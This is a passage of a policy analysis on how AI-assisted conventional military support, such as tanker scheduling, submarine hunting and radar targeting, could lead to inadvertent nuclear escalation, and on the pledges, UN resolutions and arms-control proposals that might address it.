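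Senior officers have different experience from cadets, and perhaps different attitudes. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. Each officer read one of five scenarios and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Four scenarios combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, and the fifth, a baseline, specified neither.

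When machines oversaw strategic decisions, officers' trust in AI was 18.8 per cent below the baseline and their support was 18.3 per cent below. Trust was 10.5 per cent below the baseline when humans oversaw AI-assisted strategic decisions. Officers gave the most support to AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept such systems. If so, an air force could adopt an AI planner that its own staff do not trust and might override at the wrong moment.

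*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a second experiment at the same colleges, on which features of an AI system make officers trust it. Each officer judged nine randomly generated scenarios of a large war. The scenarios varied in nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for intelligence collection, about 0.07 higher than for strikes. Officers also had more trust in systems that kept some human control and came under international regulation.

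The officers were a convenience sample (those who were available) and do not represent the US military as a whole. They also only rated descriptions, and never had to choose between an AI's route and a colleague's while a tanker ran low on fuel. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but surveys of trust cannot show whether analysts know this.

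### Lin's criteria, applied to tankers and retargeting

Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in a nuclear setting less risky. The conditions have no common scale, so Lin advises looking at how many are present instead of calculating a score. The table applies them to scheduling tankers the day before a mission and to giving a nuclear-armed aircraft a new target in flight.

| Lin's condition | Tanker scheduling | Retargeting in flight |
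|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually, but a serious one could leave an aircraft without fuel | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes, in airline and delivery scheduling | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Hours | Minutes at most |
| The output can be checked against clear facts | Mostly: fuel, distance and time | Partly: the route, but often not what is at the new target |
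| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, if staff can still schedule by hand | Yes, if the crew can keep the old target or return |
| Something can limit the damage | Spare tankers and other airfields | Recall, but only until the crew releases the weapon |

AI looks well suited to scheduling tankers but poorly suited to retargeting. Lin similarly distinguishes selecting targets in advance, when people can check each recommendation, from selecting them in real time. During retargeting, a solver or a learned policy could still answer narrower questions, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target that people have chosen. The crew can check that answer against its instruments.

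A task can move from one column towards the other during a mission. If a tanker breaks down an hour before the strike, the scheduler has to produce a new plan at once, and staff have minutes instead of hours to review it. The stakes are also higher, because the new plan may determine which nuclear-armed aircraft can continue and which must turn back.

The condition that the system should work without AI is easy to meet on paper, but an air force can easily lose that ability over time. When 20 people with Maven do work that once took 2,000, the other 1,980 are not kept in reserve in case it fails. To maintain a real fallback, an air force has to keep enough trained schedulers and have them plan some exercises by hand, which gives up part of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

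## How better conventional support could lead to escalation

A country may improve its jammers, tankers and submarine-hunting software only to fight a conventional war better. Its opponent still has to work out, perhaps during that war, what the improvements mean for its own nuclear weapons. Inadvertent escalation happens when a country escalates a conflict by doing something it did not expect its opponent to see as escalatory.

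The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea late in the Cold War. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could push leaders into decisions they do not want to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he described nuclear escalation as a "natural accompaniment" of conventional warfare. It requires neither a mindless accident nor a deliberate preference for nuclear war. Lin also bases one scenario on the view that a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start a conflict.

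### Fear of losing the retaliatory forces

Suppose one side moves drones and short-range missiles towards the roads where the other's mobile launchers patrol. It may plan to attack only conventional launchers, but the other side sees weapons that could also destroy its nuclear launchers, and it cannot inspect the software that guides those weapons.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. In the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading specialist in machine-generated fakes, disagreed, arguing that most machine learning can be manipulated. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can destabilise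 a crisis even if it doesn't work, as long as the opponent believes it does. They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a working one, presumably because its owner may be tempted to risk an attack that leaves the opponent with missiles to fire back.

The opponent would probably notice a hunt for its mobile launchers, because an attacker who wants to use conventional weapons has to bring them near the patrol areas. In RAND's model, covering one moving launcher would take three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles could do it from close by. Even conventional weapons could be enough from a few minutes' flight away, but the opportunity to use them would last only minutes.

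Exposed launchers give a leader more reason to strike first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader assigns a loss of 100 to absorbing a first strike and 90 to striking first and suffering retaliation. If the loss from peace is zero, striking first gives the smaller expected loss only when the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 90 per cent. Now suppose the launchers are so exposed that the country could not retaliate after a first strike, and the loss from absorbing one rises to 150. The threshold falls to 90/150, or 60 per cent.

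The best objection uses the same comparison. If the attack on the launchers is purely conventional, the leader may lose only 50 by absorbing it, but would lose 90 by firing, because firing would bring a nuclear reply. The leader should then hold fire even when certain that the attack is coming. "Use them or lose them" is a strong argument only if the leader expects the loss of the launchers to lead to something much worse, such as a nuclear strike or the government's overthrow, and a leader under attack may well expect this.

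A government is more likely to change its nuclear posture in peacetime than to launch suddenly. It can plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Geist and Lohn interpret Russia's Sarmat missile as such a change. Russia had once planned to give up large silo-based missiles with several warheads. Geist and Lohn think it reversed that plan partly because it feared for its mobile launchers, even though a missile in a silo has to be launched before an attack arrives.

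Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that many predictions of this kind ignore how much leaders dislike limiting their own options. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, think countries that fall behind in AI might still adopt such postures. They add that if every side understood the danger, all of them could become more cautious.

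### Radars and satellites with two purposes

A state that fears for its launchers can also try to disable the systems an adversary uses to track them. When participants in RAND's third workshop considered how to defeat a tracking system, they suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI. But some of those sensors may also be part of the adversary's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use.

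*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that Russia or China would have a military reason to attack American early-warning satellites in a conventional war. These satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, whatever the missile carries, so they help to defend bases and ships against conventional missiles. An attack on them would also deprive the United States of part of its warning of a nuclear attack.

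*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. Under crisis instability, the target fears that a disarming strike will follow and feels pressure to fire first. Under misinterpreted warning, the target mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for nuclear use. In the third, the "damage-limitation window", a state hopes to limit the damage of a nuclear war by shooting down missiles or destroying them before launch. It needs working sensors to do this, so if it is losing them, it may decide to act while it still can.

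Suppressing air defences creates the same difficulty on land. A radar that directs fighters against conventional bombers may also give warning of nuclear-armed ones, and both kinds of bomber can use a corridor through the defences. Posen's 1992 book has a chapter on air war and an appendix that models the suppression of enemy air defences.

Machine learning adds to the risk mainly through the length of target lists. An image model can recognise a radar without indicating who else depends on it. Suppose a day's list of 1,000 targets includes ten radars or command posts that also serve nuclear forces, and reviewers recognise each of them 95 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through the review is

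1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the reviewers are in a hurry and recognise each only 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.89.

Lin describes a more automated version, in which an AI has the authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that provide targeting data for conventional weapons. The side that loses the satellites could see the attack as a strategic threat, especially if its nuclear forces also used them. The nuclear risk rises in this example even though AI has no role in nuclear command.

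Commanders may find such attacks attractive early in a crisis. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains that limited or reversible cyber and space attacks show a willingness to take risks while staying out of public view, and bring a military advantage if the crisis gets worse. But the target may be unable to tell whether the damage is limited or reversible, and its own software could make this harder. In an example from McDonnell and colleagues, a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors because of a technical fault, and a model trained for early warning labels the loss a likely attack.

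A government in a conventional war expects to lose air-defence radars, so it has no obvious reason to assume that each loss is the start of a nuclear strike, even if the radar also provides nuclear warning. A conventional motive is a convincing explanation for the loss of one radar near the front, but less so for the loss of several warning satellites in one night, or of a radar far from the fighting that faces the enemy's missile fields.

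### Submarine hunts in a conventional war

In a long conventional war, a navy has good reasons to send attack submarines into an enemy's bastion. It may want to sink the enemy's attack submarines before they reach its convoys, or force the enemy to keep ships at home. Some of the submarines it meets will carry nuclear missiles. Posen's 1982 article examined this kind of risk on NATO's northern flank, where Soviet missile submarines operated close to important sea routes.

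Suppose six attack submarines and four missile submarines share a bastion. If the hunters cannot tell them apart and sink three, the chance that at least one carried nuclear missiles is

1 − (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8) ≈ 0.83.

A state whose nuclear-armed submarines are being sunk may notice only that they have stopped reporting. It cannot easily find out whether the attacker knew the submarines carried nuclear missiles, and each loss leaves it with fewer missiles for retaliation. It might move the surviving submarines, threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the attacks stop, or rely more on launching its land-based missiles early.

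A good classifier could reduce this danger. If it identifies both types correctly 90 per cent of the time and the hunters attack only what it labels an attack submarine, the chance of sinking a missile submarine among the first three falls to about 23 per cent. But the same classifier would let the navy hunt only missile submarines, and the enemy cannot check which order the crews have received.

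Horowitz sets out an argument that sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give early warning of missile submarines passing through. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean sought to build datasets of ocean conditions and use reinforcement learning to outperform people at tracking. Navies have good tactical reasons to want such tools, but on this argument they could also weaken an opponent's confidence in its second strike. Horowitz considers it far from clear, however, that sensors and uncrewed vehicles will reveal enough of the ocean to have that effect. Even in known narrow passages, navies would need so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI.

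The main argument against this route is that it would be slow. As the search examples showed, finding submarines in a bastion takes weeks or months, so leaders could warn each other or call off the hunt between losses. Russia and China also have missiles on land, so losing one submarine would not disarm them. Britain would have much more to fear from such a loss because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

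### Aircraft that look like a nuclear attack

A conventional raid by dual-capable aircraft needs the same tankers, escorts and jammers as a nuclear one. An opponent watching on radar can see the formation but not which weapons it carries. An exercise can look similar, and a feint is meant to look like a real attack.

The opponent may use a model that learns the normal pattern of flights and raises an alarm when it changes. Suppose the model raises an alarm for 95 per cent of real nuclear raids and 2 per cent of other large formations. If one formation in 10,000 is a nuclear raid in peacetime, the chance that an alarm is for a real raid is less than half a per cent. In a war, leaders might think the share is one in 100, and they would then put the chance at 32 per cent.

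That figure would be badly wrong, because conventional raids in a war use the same supporting aircraft. If half of them set off the alarm, the chance that an alarm means a nuclear raid is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent. The model has barely improved on the original guess of 1 per cent. Officers who still believed the peacetime error rate would overestimate the danger about 17 times, and automation bias would make them less likely to question it.

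More data do not always expose such a mistake. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would report. Somebody had to look outside that data to identify the false alarm. Geist and Lohn note that an enemy could also try to deceive a trained model by moving its forces in a particular pattern.

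A strong objection is that bombers take hours to arrive and their commanders can recall them, so the defender does not have to answer a suspicious formation with a nuclear launch. It can send up fighters, call the other capital or wait. NATO also announces its main nuclear exercise beforehand. The defender would probably raise its alert level, moving launchers out of their garrisons and bombers to other airfields. The danger comes when the first side sees those movements and has to decide whether they are defensive. A state already worried about its own launchers may see the aircraft as more threatening than it otherwise would.

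### Losses that arrive faster than explanations

Better support can also speed up a conventional war so much that leaders do not have time to understand it. Suppose a country has 50 important military sites, and its staff need six hours to judge whether an attack is aimed at its nuclear forces. If the enemy destroys five sites a day, the country loses about one during those six hours. If the enemy destroys five an hour, the country loses 30, and the staff's judgment is out of date by the time they reach it.

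McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who hears that an attack on a nuclear base has begun, believes the enemy could disarm the country within minutes, and might choose a nuclear response before learning whether the attack extends beyond that base. They also describe a race in which the United States, Russia and China each speed up their decisions to gain an advantage and all end up with less time to decide. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning.

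The physical limits on a nuclear decision have not changed much, and better tanker scheduling or radar classification does not shorten a missile's flight. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. According to McDonnell and colleagues, crews need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order to respond. If officials spend another five minutes assessing the attack, the leader has 10 to 20 minutes left to decide.

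Horowitz also argues that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional wars that quickly go badly, so even a rapid defeat need not break deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a fast conventional campaign could damage both. Speed is therefore probably most dangerous when forces are entangled in this way and the attacks also destroy the links leaders use to find out what is happening.

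### Russian and Chinese views

These routes to escalation depend on what the opponent believes, so Russian and Chinese writing is important evidence. In the Carnegie volume *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that even a local non-nuclear conflict could grow rapidly and unintentionally into a global nuclear war. They think politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate this danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. If so, Russian officials might suspect that an American accident was deliberate.

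Official Russian statements show concern about American technology. McDonnell and colleagues quote a December 2021 briefing for foreign defence attachés in which Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, included AI in the "security equation" that Russia wanted to discuss with the United States. They list potential Russian worries, such as satellites that track mobile missiles and swarms of drones that destroy command posts and air defences. They also cite Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, as saying that autonomous robots could dramatically affect anti-submarine warfare.

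The fear that mobile missiles could be found and destroyed has some historical basis. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s that was meant to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on Soviet mobile launchers. B-2 crews would have carried out the plans. The technology was not ready, but a Russian planner who knows of the project has a reason to expect another attempt.

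Authoritative Chinese texts contain very little about how China would use AI in its own nuclear operations, and this lack of information could itself increase American suspicion. More is available on conventional warfare. McDonnell and colleagues cite Chinese military writings on "intelligent warfare", which would include large-scale attacks by uncrewed weapons. One is a 2018 article in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces. Chinese academics also often discuss how China would be vulnerable if it did not keep up with foreign progress in AI-assisted detection and targeting.

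### Could a disarming strike become practical?

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, argues that AI could make such a strike possible for the United States or China by the mid-2030s. The argument relies less on targeting software than on AI doing most of the research and design work, which would make satellites, interceptors and precise missiles far cheaper. The most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most launchers are in their garrisons, most submarines are in port and bombers are on their airfields. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. The attacker would still have to find the few submarines at sea and shoot down whatever the defender managed to launch.

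The forecast may be too cautious about software. In it, AI completes several-day tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 AI agents were already often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast also has experiments eventually limiting the pace of research, however capable the AI becomes. The scheme includes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space, and building and testing it would take far more than design work.

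Critics reply that the attacker needs nearly complete success against every part of the enemy's force at once. Take 10 submarines and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 10 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
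| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Adding other forces makes the attacker's task harder. If the same country also has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying every launcher is 37 per cent. The chance of destroying all the launchers and submarines is 13 per cent.

The outcomes of attacks on different submarines may not be independent. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 per cent chance of exposing all ten submarines in a fleet and otherwise exposes none. If every exposed submarine is sunk, the chance of destroying any particular submarine is 90 per cent, and so is the chance of destroying all ten. There is a 10 per cent chance that the whole fleet survives. An attacker could test the sensor by following submarines in peacetime, but could not rehearse sinking all of them at the same moment.

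Missile defence would have to stop the weapons that survived. Suppose one submarine remains, with 64 warheads. According to the blog post, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 and let about 40 through. Even a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would let at least one of the 64 through nearly half the time.

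The critics argue more convincingly about whether a sensible government would attack, but the danger remains because attacker and defender view the same odds differently. A 35 per cent chance of complete success is far too low for an attacker who would otherwise face retaliation, but a defender who believes it has a 35 per cent chance of losing its whole submarine force will want to reduce that risk. Geist and Lohn point out that a state could also use such a capability to win concessions in a crisis without attacking. In a later book, Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

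Conventional support matters most in a crisis. An attacker needs few drones or jammers to strike launchers in their garrisons and bombers on their airfields, because it knows where they are. Once the defender has dispersed them, the attacker has to search for them and suppress the defences that protect them. The defender can counter years of preparation for a surprise attack by dispersing its forces within hours or days, but it needs warning first, and the movement may alarm the other side.

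Fear of a rival's future advantage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the risks of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. If governments believe that the winner could dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before a rival wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would bring such power, but a government may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

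### CNA's workshops

CNA tried to look at risks and benefits together. It first used English, Russian and Mandarin sources to record how the United States, Russia and China were using AI in nuclear operations. CNA rated it almost certain (95 to 99 per cent) that the United States was pursuing machine learning to recognise mobile launchers in images, and likely (55 to 80 per cent) that the country was exploring AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft to help bombers or cruise missiles reach their targets.

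The researchers then described plausible AI-equipped nuclear forces for about 2035 and held two one-day workshops with the same design but different experts. Participants received a loose conflict scenario and suggested how the three countries' forces could interact. They then sorted risks and opportunities into three groups: accidents, unauthorised use and failed missions; escalation by badly informed leaders; and deliberate escalation by leaders who understood the situation.

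McDonnell and colleagues found that AI could raise the risk, through technical faults, human error or changes in the military balance, but could also lower it. They considered the effect of better non-nuclear forces uncertain. For example, if conventional missiles with better target recognition replaced a nuclear barrage, the attacker would have less need for nuclear weapons, but the victim would have more reason to use its own.

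They reached no overall judgement, because the effect depends on what each country builds, how well it works and how other countries perceive it. They compare the problem with an older attempt to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, which failed because the same object could serve either purpose. Barbed wire, for example, protects a defender's trenches but also helps an attacker hold captured ground.

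The design supports little more than that conclusion, because experts who brainstorm can show that a chain of events is plausible but not how often it would occur. The same limit applies to RAND's workshops. Horowitz considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect strategic stability.

### When better support makes nuclear war less likely

Several of the same tools could also reduce the risk of escalation. Software could tell attack submarines from missile submarines and check a conventional target list against known parts of an opponent's nuclear command. McDonnell and colleagues propose a similar system to identify routine exercises, missile tests and reconnaissance flights that are likely to cross an opponent's red lines in a crisis. The main difficulty is that governments often keep those lines vague.

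Faster analysis can give leaders more time. Before the missile crisis of 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American aircraft photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and analysts alerting senior officials. A model that found the missiles in minutes would have given the White House another day to think. Better warning could also reduce false alarms, although Geist and Lohn caution that a state confident that it can predict escalation might take more risks.

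AI could also help nuclear forces survive. It could schedule the movement of launchers, manage decoys and detect intrusions into communications networks. If an enemy disabled some warning satellites, software could search for commercial or allied ones to take over part of their work. That would reduce the pressures Acton describes, because a government that lost a few satellites would still have some warning of an attack.

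Conventional escorts and jammers can make a deterrent threat more believable. Geist and Lohn cite British defence minister Denis Healey's estimate that American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Allied crews who help fly the mission may provide some of that reassurance.

Better support could also allow a smaller arsenal. In the three-step example of an air strike, it raised a nuclear aircraft's chance of success from 0.486 to 0.648. A government that wants an average of 50 successful strikes would need about 103 aircraft before the improvement and about 77 after it. Whether this calms an opponent depends on what the government does with the other 26. If it keeps all 103, the opponent would have to expect about 67 successful strikes instead of 50.

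The effect may also change over time. RAND's participants agreed that the riskiest period comes right after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. According to Horowitz, users typically trust a technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He thinks a little distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against overconfidence. An air force that introduces new tracking software during a crisis therefore takes a particular risk, because its officers have had no time to learn the software's limits and its opponent can only guess at them.

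## Arms control for conventional systems with nuclear effects

No arms control agreement limits software used to hunt submarines or help suppress radars. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, but a government could keep that promise while training a model to find a rival's missile launchers. Much of the danger described in the last section comes from a country's ability to threaten another country's nuclear weapons, which the promises don't address.

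### The human-control pledges

Lin quotes the main pledges, which differ in how much they cover.

| Pledge | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, politically and at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| United States, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
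| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop". The US-Chinese statement is the narrowest, since it covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", not the information behind that decision. The wording shared by the United States, Britain and France could cover some conventional support. If a nuclear strike cannot succeed without a tanker, scheduling that tanker is arguably critical to carrying out the decision. But having an officer approve the schedule would probably satisfy the pledge, regardless of how well the scheduling software works.

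Lin finds the pledges useful but too vague. A fully automated chain could start with satellite data and end with a confident recommendation to the national leader. This would technically meet the promise because a human still decides, but the leader would know only what the software had reported. It is also unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing warnings or recommending targets.

Even a clear pledge about nuclear decisions would not cover a navy's use of a sonar classifier in a conventional war. But the navy's opponent may have to make a nuclear decision if it loses a missile submarine as a result.

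### Votes, summits and an expired treaty

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they ensure this. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, including those that had already made pledges of their own. The demand might cover a warning radar that also serves conventional air defence, but not sonar used to hunt submarines.

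On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The American delegation saw a risk of "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution comes closer to addressing conventional systems with nuclear effects because it is not limited to nuclear command, but it only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

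Other talks have produced little that applies to conventional support for nuclear strikes. UN negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an aim of developing rules by 2028, after Russian opposition weakened the text (AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Those negotiations concern weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, so they might not cover a program that reports a likely launcher to an officer, who then orders a strike.

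Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits. The 2024 summit in Seoul ended with a non-binding document that included human control over nuclear use, but China did not endorse the document. SIPRI notes that the organisers postponed the third summit.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came closest to addressing the gap. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the final document mentioned human control and measures to reduce the risks of "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Many states supported the human-control wording, and the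 Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that several wanted it stronger. The third revision replaced that wording with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, according to *One Day To Go*, by hassanelbahtimy.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The conference failed on 22 May, mainly over a sentence about Iran, so even the weaker wording was not adopted. *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) reports that in early December the 75 states that have ratified a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons because of the risks of AI. No nuclear power attended the meeting.

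New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Donald Trump had turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked on a successor, and there were still no negotiations in December (Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)). New START limited warheads, missiles and bombers, but not tankers, jammers or sonar. It also prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance, a protection that lapsed with the treaty.

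On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, but noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. The new dialogue is still the most likely place to discuss conventional support for nuclear strikes, because all three governments hunt one another's forces or fear that someone is hunting theirs.

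### Why inspecting software is so hard

Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph a missile silo under construction or a submarine in a shipyard, but software offers nothing similar to photograph. In a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), Andrew Fishberg, an AI researcher at MIT, points out that algorithms have no isotopic signature, the mix of atoms that inspectors can use to identify nuclear material. A data centre used for weapons also looks like any other data centre.

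Lin argues that limits on military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with very intrusive inspections. An inspector in a computer room cannot tell what the machines are doing without seeing the code that is running, and a determined cheater could easily disguise the code's purpose.

Suppose five of a navy's 1,000 computers run a forbidden model, and inspectors examine 20 computers at random. They have about a 10 per cent chance of examining at least one of the five. If they do find the model and watch the crew delete it, the navy can replace it with a hidden copy almost at once, whereas a shipyard needs years to replace a submarine. A 10-gigabyte file takes 80 seconds to cross a link that carries a billion bits a second.

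The same software also serves many missions. A detector that finds trucks can be used to find nuclear launchers, conventional launchers or relief convoys after an earthquake. Banning the detector would deprive its owner of all those uses, while banning only one use would require inspectors to know what the operator was looking for on a given day. Lin adds that to accept a ban, a government would have to value its rival's restraint more than the civilian and military benefits it was giving up, even though it couldn't confirm that restraint.

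### Looking at hardware and conduct instead

An agreement does not have to limit code, however. Arms control negotiators have long limited agreements to objects and behaviour that other countries can see. Under the US-Soviet treaties of the Cold War, the two sides counted missile launchers but did not inspect the missiles' guidance software.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide missile interceptors. The United States could check compliance with this rule from satellite images, without knowing what software a radar ran. In 1983, its satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the rule, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

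Negotiators also found ways to distinguish similar aircraft. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, required bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles to look different from bombers of the same type that were not. The difference had to relate to the mission, so different paint was not enough. A modern agreement could require something similar of drones that carry jammers, but not of drones whose only change is a better classifier, because new software does not alter a drone's appearance.

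Limits on hardware answer Lin's argument only when the dangerous capability needs more or different hardware, such as a fleet of radar satellites or a line of sensors on the seabed. They do not cover improvements to equipment a country already has. Lin's argument holds for limits on AI capabilities, but it does not rule out limits on where a submarine goes or which radar an air force attacks.

### Six proposals compared

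The proposals in the table are all meant to make conventional operations less threatening to nuclear forces. None would require an inspector to read code, although testing standards come close to requiring this.

| Proposal | What it limits | How others would see compliance | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine sanctuaries | Submarine hunting in agreed waters | The defender's own sensors | The United States |
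| Limits on trailing | Following missile submarines | Only if the trailed crew detects the follower | The navy with the quietest attack submarines |
| Notice of exercises | Surprise | Comparing the notice with observed flights | Air forces that rely on secrecy |
| Separate sensors | Sharing between nuclear and conventional forces | Partly, from launches and construction | Countries that must buy two systems |
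| No attacks on nuclear warning systems | Targets in a conventional war | Damage is visible, jamming and hacking less so | The side with more to gain by blinding the other |
| Testing standards | Fielding poorly tested software | Mostly through voluntary disclosure | Whoever is in a hurry |

#### Sanctuaries and trailing

In a sanctuary, a country's missile submarines could patrol without foreign attack submarines hunting them. Sanctuaries would suit Russia and China, which already rely on bastions. The United States would give up an option its navy has valued. In the 1980s, the US Navy's published Maritime Strategy included attacks on Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war.

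The defender would have to check compliance on its own. A square sanctuary of 500,000 square kilometres has a boundary about 2,800 km long. If each seabed sensor detects intruders within 10 km, covering the whole boundary takes about 140 sensors, or half as many if two sides are coast. A quiet attack submarine might still get through undetected, because 10 km is an optimistic range against one.

A sanctuary would make submarines easier to find if an adversary broke the agreement and hunted inside it. The ten hunters in the earlier search example would need ten days instead of 60 to reach a 62 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, because the sanctuary is a sixth the size of the area in that example. The defender would therefore want the right to leave the sanctuary, and Britain and France, whose submarines hide in the open Atlantic, would be unwise to confine theirs at all. A sanctuary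 in the South China Sea would also alarm China's neighbours, who would see foreign navies accepting Chinese control over disputed waters.

A rule against trailing submarines would be hard to verify. The best trail is one that the followed crew never notices, so the victim would not detect the most dangerous violations. Proving that no trail took place would mean revealing where both submarines had been. A ban only on trailing with active sonar would be easier to verify because the followed crew can hear the pulses. But it would still allow quiet passive trailing, which better classifiers help with most.

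Countries could instead limit the number of attack submarines, since many of them can be counted in port from satellite images. But attack submarines also protect convoys, fire conventional missiles and gather intelligence, so the United States would be giving up conventional strength to reassure Russia and China about their nuclear forces. Its allies in Asia would probably object first, followed by the Senate.

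#### Notice of exercises

Governments could build on a 1989 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year. They could extend such notices to dual-capable fighters and the tankers, escorts and jammers that support them, and include China, Britain and France. NATO would give up little, because it already publicly announces its main nuclear exercise.

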